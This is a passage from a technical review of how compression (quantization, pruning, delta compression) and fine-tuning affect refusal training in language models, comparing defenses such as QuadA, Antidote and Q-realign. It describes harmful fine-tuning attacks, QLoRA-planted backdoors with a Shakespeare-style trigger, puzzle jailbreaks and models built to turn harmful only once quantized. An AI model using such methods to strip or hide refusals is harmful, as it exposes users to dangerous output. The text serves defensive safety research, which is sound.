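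The experiments on selecting layers support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues chose four layers by adding noise to one layer at a time, then quantizing one at a time, and measuring how much the loss on safety data rose. They also tried choosing layers by two pruning scores, including Wanda's. All three versions had an attack success rate of 7.0% at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, the rates were 9.0% for their own method, 13.7% for Wanda's score and 11.3% for the other score. Models that are almost indistinguishable at full precision can therefore differ by several points after rounding, perhaps because a tiny update changes which way many weights round. The drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is smaller than that spread. It amounts to seven answers, since the rates imply a test of about 300 requests.

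Kaya found that the pattern of the error matters even when errors are equal in size, and the results for weight noise also suggest this. In the original model, noise raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.3 to 20.8, while rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it only to 9.0. Yet noise increased the attack success rate by 6.0 points, less than the 10.3-point increase from rounding.

Quantization had a different effect on a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Using 4-bit weights slightly lowered its attack success rate, from 29.7% to 27.7%, and lowered that of the safety-trained version from 11.0% to 8.7%. Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well broke the model, raising its perplexity above 3,000. HarmBench's classifier then gave an attack success rate of 0%, another safety classifier gave 72.3%, and a search for refusal phrases gave 100%. With only one of these measures, the broken model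 could have appeared perfectly safe or completely unsafe.

Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models on harmful data, so they don't show whether the extra training also increased resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It might not have, since more ordinary safety training gave Llama-2-7b-Chat no such resistance in tests by Rosati and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that more ordinary safety training can improve robustness to compression without increasing resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

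### Training refusal with noise in the activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied methods that speed up a model by computing its activations less exactly. These include rounding activations to fewer bits, setting small ones to zero, and replacing complicated functions with polynomials so the model can process encrypted text. All leave the weights at full precision.

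Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally complied with 0.2% of AdvBench requests. With SmoothQuant, a common quantizer, it complied with 41.9% at 8-bit activations and 55.2% at 4-bit. Setting half of the activations to zero raised the rate to 57.1%, although perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 8.57. These increases are far larger than those in the tests by Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave every model the same generic prompt template instead of its own chat format, which could have made refusals easier to disrupt.

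They then added random noise of increasing strength to ten chat models. Harmful compliance rose while the text still made sense, then fell once the noise was strong enough to turn the output into gibberish. It peaked at 69.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Noise in the first few layers caused nearly all the damage. Harmful prompts normally produce similar activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat's first layer, but noise scattered these activations among those of harmless prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues think this is how the noise bypasses refusal.

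Their defense, QuadA, uses each of these findings:

1. For each model, they find the noise level that causes the most harmful compliance and the early layers that are most sensitive to it.
2. They train the model on pairs of safe and harmful replies, with noise of that strength in those layers. The loss is the direct preference optimization loss, which TAR also uses for refusal.
3. They add a term that rewards similar first-layer activations across the training prompts, to keep harmful prompts clustered together.

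QuadA and Vaccine both disturb hidden activations during safety training and remove the disturbance afterward. The main difference is that QuadA draws its noise at random, while Vaccine computes the most damaging direction. QuadA also disturbs only the first four to seven layers, which makes it more like Targeted Vaccine than the original Vaccine.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the equal-training control by giving each model the same preference training without noise. This ordinary training helped little: under the most damaging noise, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 61.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2% after QuadA. Across all ten models, the rates were 35.6–81.2% after training without noise and at most 1.1% with QuadA. The special training clearly accounts for most of the gain here, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

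The benefit was oddly sensitive to the strength of the training noise. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained with noise 10% stronger than the most damaging level, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 45.8%. Such a small change in training should barely affect a model that had become broadly tolerant of noise, and they don't explain why it did. They measured usefulness only by perplexity on ordinary text, which wouldn't show whether the defended models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

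QuadA also protected against jailbreaks. An attack that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded on 75.3% of requests with the original Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% after preference training without noise and 0.2% with QuadA. But the tests of robustness to approximation used simulated noise, not an actual quantizer. Rounding the weights would shift the activations the same way each time the model received the same input, whereas the training noise changes each time.

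The defended models did not go through harmful fine-tuning either. The nearest evidence comes from the random-noise version of Vaccine, which resisted harmful fine-tuning only a little unless it lost a lot of accuracy. Training with random noise can evidently teach a model to refuse under random noise, but it seems to do little against an attacker who follows the gradient. The two studies used different models and put the noise in different places, so confirming this would require testing both methods on the same model.

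## When a model is both fine-tuned and compressed

Users who adapt a released model often both fine-tune and compress it. They may fine-tune the 16-bit model and then compress the result, or compress the model first and then fine-tune it, which takes much less memory. QLoRA, a common method for the second approach, trains low-rank adapters A and B alongside the frozen 4-bit weights Q(W).

| Order | Final weights | What must hold for refusals to survive |
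|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, then compress | Q(W + ΔW) | The model resists fine-tuning at full precision, and rounding spares the refusals that remain |
| Compress, then fine-tune | Q(W) + BA | The model still resists fine-tuning after rounding has changed the defended weights |

Whether a defense works can depend on whether the model is fine-tuned or compressed first. If rounding erased a model's resistance to fine-tuning but not its refusals, the defense would still work against an attack that came before compression, but not against one that came after. The reverse can also happen if an attack leaves refusals only slightly more likely than compliance and later compression makes compliance more likely.

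Compressing a model after harmful fine-tuning also changes whatever the attacker added. Three methods use this effect to repair the model, one by pruning and two by quantization.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Vaccine and representation noising tend to fail when a customer's fine-tuning uses a high learning rate or many epochs, settings that some tasks need. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) therefore repairs the model after fine-tuning, regardless of how the training was done. It uses Wanda's scores in reverse, deleting the weights that score highest on harmful questions and answers.

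In one experiment, Llama2-7B received safety training and was then fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 5,000 sentiment examples, a fifth of them replaced with harmful ones. Pruning with Antidote lowered the harmful score from 79.4% to 64.6% and accuracy on the sentiment task from 95.2% to 93.4%. Without pruning, the Vaccine model scored 81.5% and the model with representation noising 77.9%, so neither defense helped much. The ordinary model had a harmful score of 52.3% even after fine-tuning on purely harmless data, and pruning didn't improve on that. Antidote thus removed roughly half of the rise caused by the harmful examples.

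Pruning more weights lowers both the harmful score and accuracy. Deleting 1% of the weights gave a harmful score of 73.6% and an accuracy of 95.0%, while deleting 25% gave 57.0% and 80.1%. On school mathematics, deleting even 5% lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%. The paper gives 20% as the default, but its main results match those it reports for 10%.

Most of Antidote's benefit seems to come from deleting weights that are important for almost any text, rather than specifically harmful ones. In one test, the harmful score averaged 67.4% across four proportions of harmful training data when harmful text guided the pruning, and 68.5% when harmless task data did. In the main experiment, the average at the same proportions was about 79% without pruning.

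Huang and colleagues also tried Vaccine and Antidote together, a rare test of a fine-tuning defense followed by pruning. Across three attack strengths, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers an average of 81.1% of the time before pruning, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary model. After pruning, the averages were 61.0% and 63.4%. Vaccine did not help the model resist harmful fine-tuning here, but it gave a slight advantage after pruning. However, this pruning targeted harmful answers, unlike pruning for compression.

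### A re-test on other models

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested Antidote against a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates. They used QLoRA to train small models to comply with harmful requests that followed a long Shakespeare-style sentence. The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with before and after pruning. Base models have had no instruction or safety training.

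| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3B, base | 64 | 98 | 4 | 88 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 84 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, base | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Antidote helped only the instruction-tuned Llama. It failed on all three base models and made the two Llama ones worse. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the backdoor had hardly worked, so there was little to repair.

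Li and colleagues suggest that pruning the base models removed weights needed for normal behavior. The test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the replies behind the jump from 4% to 88% may be nonsense rather than harmful advice. The jump may also have occurred because a base model has no earlier refusal training for pruning to uncover. In the original Antidote tests, every model had gone through safety training before the attack.

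### Choosing quantization settings that restore refusals

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, build the repair into quantization. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly separated activations in the middle and later layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and that harmful fine-tuning brings the two groups closer together. Their method chooses quantization settings that move them apart again:

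1. On the original chat model, train a simple linear classifier for each layer to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. This takes 1,000 prompts and about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.
2. After fine-tuning, run 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through the model.
3. Layer by layer, adjust the settings that scale the activations and limit the range of the weights before rounding. The weights themselves receive no further training.

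Step 3 uses a different loss for each kind of prompt. For a harmless prompt, the quantized layer should give the same output as before:

‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

Here h is the layer's activation and W its weights, and the hats mark the quantized versions. For a harmful prompt, the activation should lie well on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary:

λ · log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = v·ĥ + c

The classifier supplies v and c, and z is positive on the harmful side. Without the factor λ, an activation with z = −1 has a loss of 1.31, while one with z = 2 has a loss of 0.13. The model can then detect harmful requests again, which should trigger whatever refusal behavior remains.

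One test of Q-realign used Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca with 5% harmful examples. With 8-bit weights and activations, Q-realign lowered the harmful score from 40.38% to 7.88%, while general-knowledge accuracy fell only from 47.97% to 47.23%. With 10% harmful examples, the method also worked on other models and, for Llama, with 4-bit weights.

| Model and precision after repair | Harmful score before | Harmful score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
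|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 8-bit weights and activations | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit weights | 44.2 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit weights and activations | 44.2 | 2.9 | 48.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, 8-bit weights and activations | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit weights and activations | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The 2.9% in the third row isn't a success, because the model had become less coherent. The two metrics, harmful answers and task accuracy, don't measure whether a repaired model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

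The calibration data matter much more in Q-realign than in Antidote. When Tan and colleagues reduced the share of harmful prompts from 75% to 50%, Llama's harmful score rose from 8.7% to 15.8%. With only harmful prompts, nothing preserved the model's ordinary behavior, and its answers became incoherent. The repair therefore depends heavily on an explicit safety objective that ordinary quantizers lack. In that respect, Q-realign resembles a brief round of safety training done through the quantization settings.

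### Compressing only the fine-tuning update

A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the original once and compressing only each version's changes. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, tested what this does to harmful fine-tuning. They used an existing method, BitDelta, which keeps only the sign of each weight's change and one shared size γ for each matrix:

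W′ = W_original + γ · sign(W_fine-tuned − W_original)

The size γ starts as the average absolute change. Changes of 0.004, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.001 average 0.002 in size, so they become 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. BitDelta then adjusts γ so that the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's on sample text. If the changes follow a bell curve, the initial compression error is about 60% of the norm of the update. BitDelta leaves the original weights unchanged.

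The team fine-tuned four chat models on 100 harmful examples for three epochs. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Whole model quantized with GPTQ | Whole model quantized to 8 bits | Only the update compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.01 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 1.46 |
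| Mistral-7B | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.92 |

Compression lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 3.34 to 1.13, the 66% reduction that the paper emphasizes. Since the scale starts at 1 and the model scored 1.10 before the attack, compression removed nearly all of the added harm. Mistral kept most of the added harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety depends on a fixed system prompt, which fine-tuning easily overrides.

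BitDelta compresses harmful and useful changes alike. After harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, compressing the update lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 63.9% to 57.6%. Using two or three bits preserved more of the model's ability but let slightly more attacks succeed. The calibration is designed to reproduce the fine-tuned model, including its harmful behavior, so the gain in safety is a side effect. BitDelta also requires a trusted original model, and someone who controls the weights can skip the compression.

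### Ordinary compression as a repair

In the same experiment, quantizing the whole fine-tuned model left the harm almost unchanged, whereas 4-bit rounding can bring back unlearned knowledge by erasing small changes made in training. Bit width may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues do not give one for GPTQ, and 8-bit rounding barely affected unlearned models either. Harmful fine-tuning may also produce larger or more consistent changes than unlearning, which usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behavior.

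Compression can therefore undo a harmful update as well as a protective one, depending on what it compresses. BitDelta distorts only the update and leaves the safe original weights unchanged, whereas a standard quantizer rounds the sum of the two and does nothing to favor the original.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary compression made another unattacked model, Qwen3-4B, less safe. The model complied with 35.9% of 426 harmful prompts at 16 bits and 44.1% at 4 bits. An attack designed for the 4-bit version added 20 tokens to each prompt. It raised the 4-bit rate only to 46.2% and lowered the 16-bit rate to 32.6%. Much of the extra compliance was superficial, but the same prompt could make one version more cautious and the other more compliant.

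An attacker can also fine-tune a model so that it behaves well at full precision and becomes harmful only after quantization. This is possible because many different 16-bit models round to the same 4-bit model. Anyone who plans to run the compressed version therefore has to test that version.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

QLoRA training can remove refusals from a quantized model about as easily as ordinary fine-tuning removes them from a 16-bit model. Chen and colleagues used QLoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of data. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests.

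| Training data | 8-bit model | 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chats | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Examples that teach obedience without toxic content | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Directly harmful examples | 83.2% | 85.3% |

The training data made a far larger difference than the number of bits. The experiment didn't include the same adapter training on a 16-bit model, so it doesn't show whether quantization made the model easier to attack. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) claims more broadly that aggressive quantization such as 4-bit QLoRA can substantially degrade safety, but QLoRA also involves training, so this claim doesn't isolate the effect of quantization either.

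Further safety training can repair a model that has been both fine-tuned and compressed. Chen and colleagues build preference pairs by giving each prompt to both the original and the quantized model and treating the original's reply as the better one. For the QLoRA model, ordinary preference training on these pairs lowered the attack success rate to 2.4%. Their own method, Q-resafe, reached the same rate in about a third of the computing time.

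They also report that Q-resafe raises the attack success rate by only 13.6 points when the dataset is harmful, compared with up to 92.3 points for methods that train on the dataset directly. But Q-resafe generates new replies to the dataset's prompts and uses the safe original model as the one to imitate, so the comparison doesn't show that a repaired model would resist someone who trained it on harmful replies.

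Le proposes a different repair that projects the adapters of a quantized model back into directions associated with safety. Li and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, Safe LoRA, on their QLoRA backdoors. Safe LoRA uses the weight difference between a base model and its chat version as the safe direction, then projects the adapter layers that deviate most from that direction back onto it. Compliance with triggered requests fell by 8 to 26 percentage points on four of the five models and stayed at 100% on the fifth. Safe LoRA did not cause a collapse like the one after Antidote, but both 3B Llama models still complied with at least 62% of triggered requests.

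All of these repairs come after the attack. No published experiment appears to have taken a model with a fine-tuning defense, quantized it, fine-tuned it on harmful data and then measured its refusals. The closest is another test by Li and colleagues, who separately applied three defenses, including Vaccine and representation noising, to each of three small models. They then used QLoRA to plant a backdoor that changes the model's answer in a sentiment task. In all nine combinations, the backdoor worked on 98–100% of inputs with the trigger.

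That result concerns classification, not refusal. The attack also hides its trigger in the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and Li and colleagues say the defenses failed because this bypasses them. The test didn't include a 16-bit version of the attack, so we can't tell whether quantization contributed to the failure.

Another reason to doubt that TAR would hold is that QLoRA trains small added matrices. Attacks that train such matrices largely defeated TAR's protection of removed knowledge even at 16 bits.
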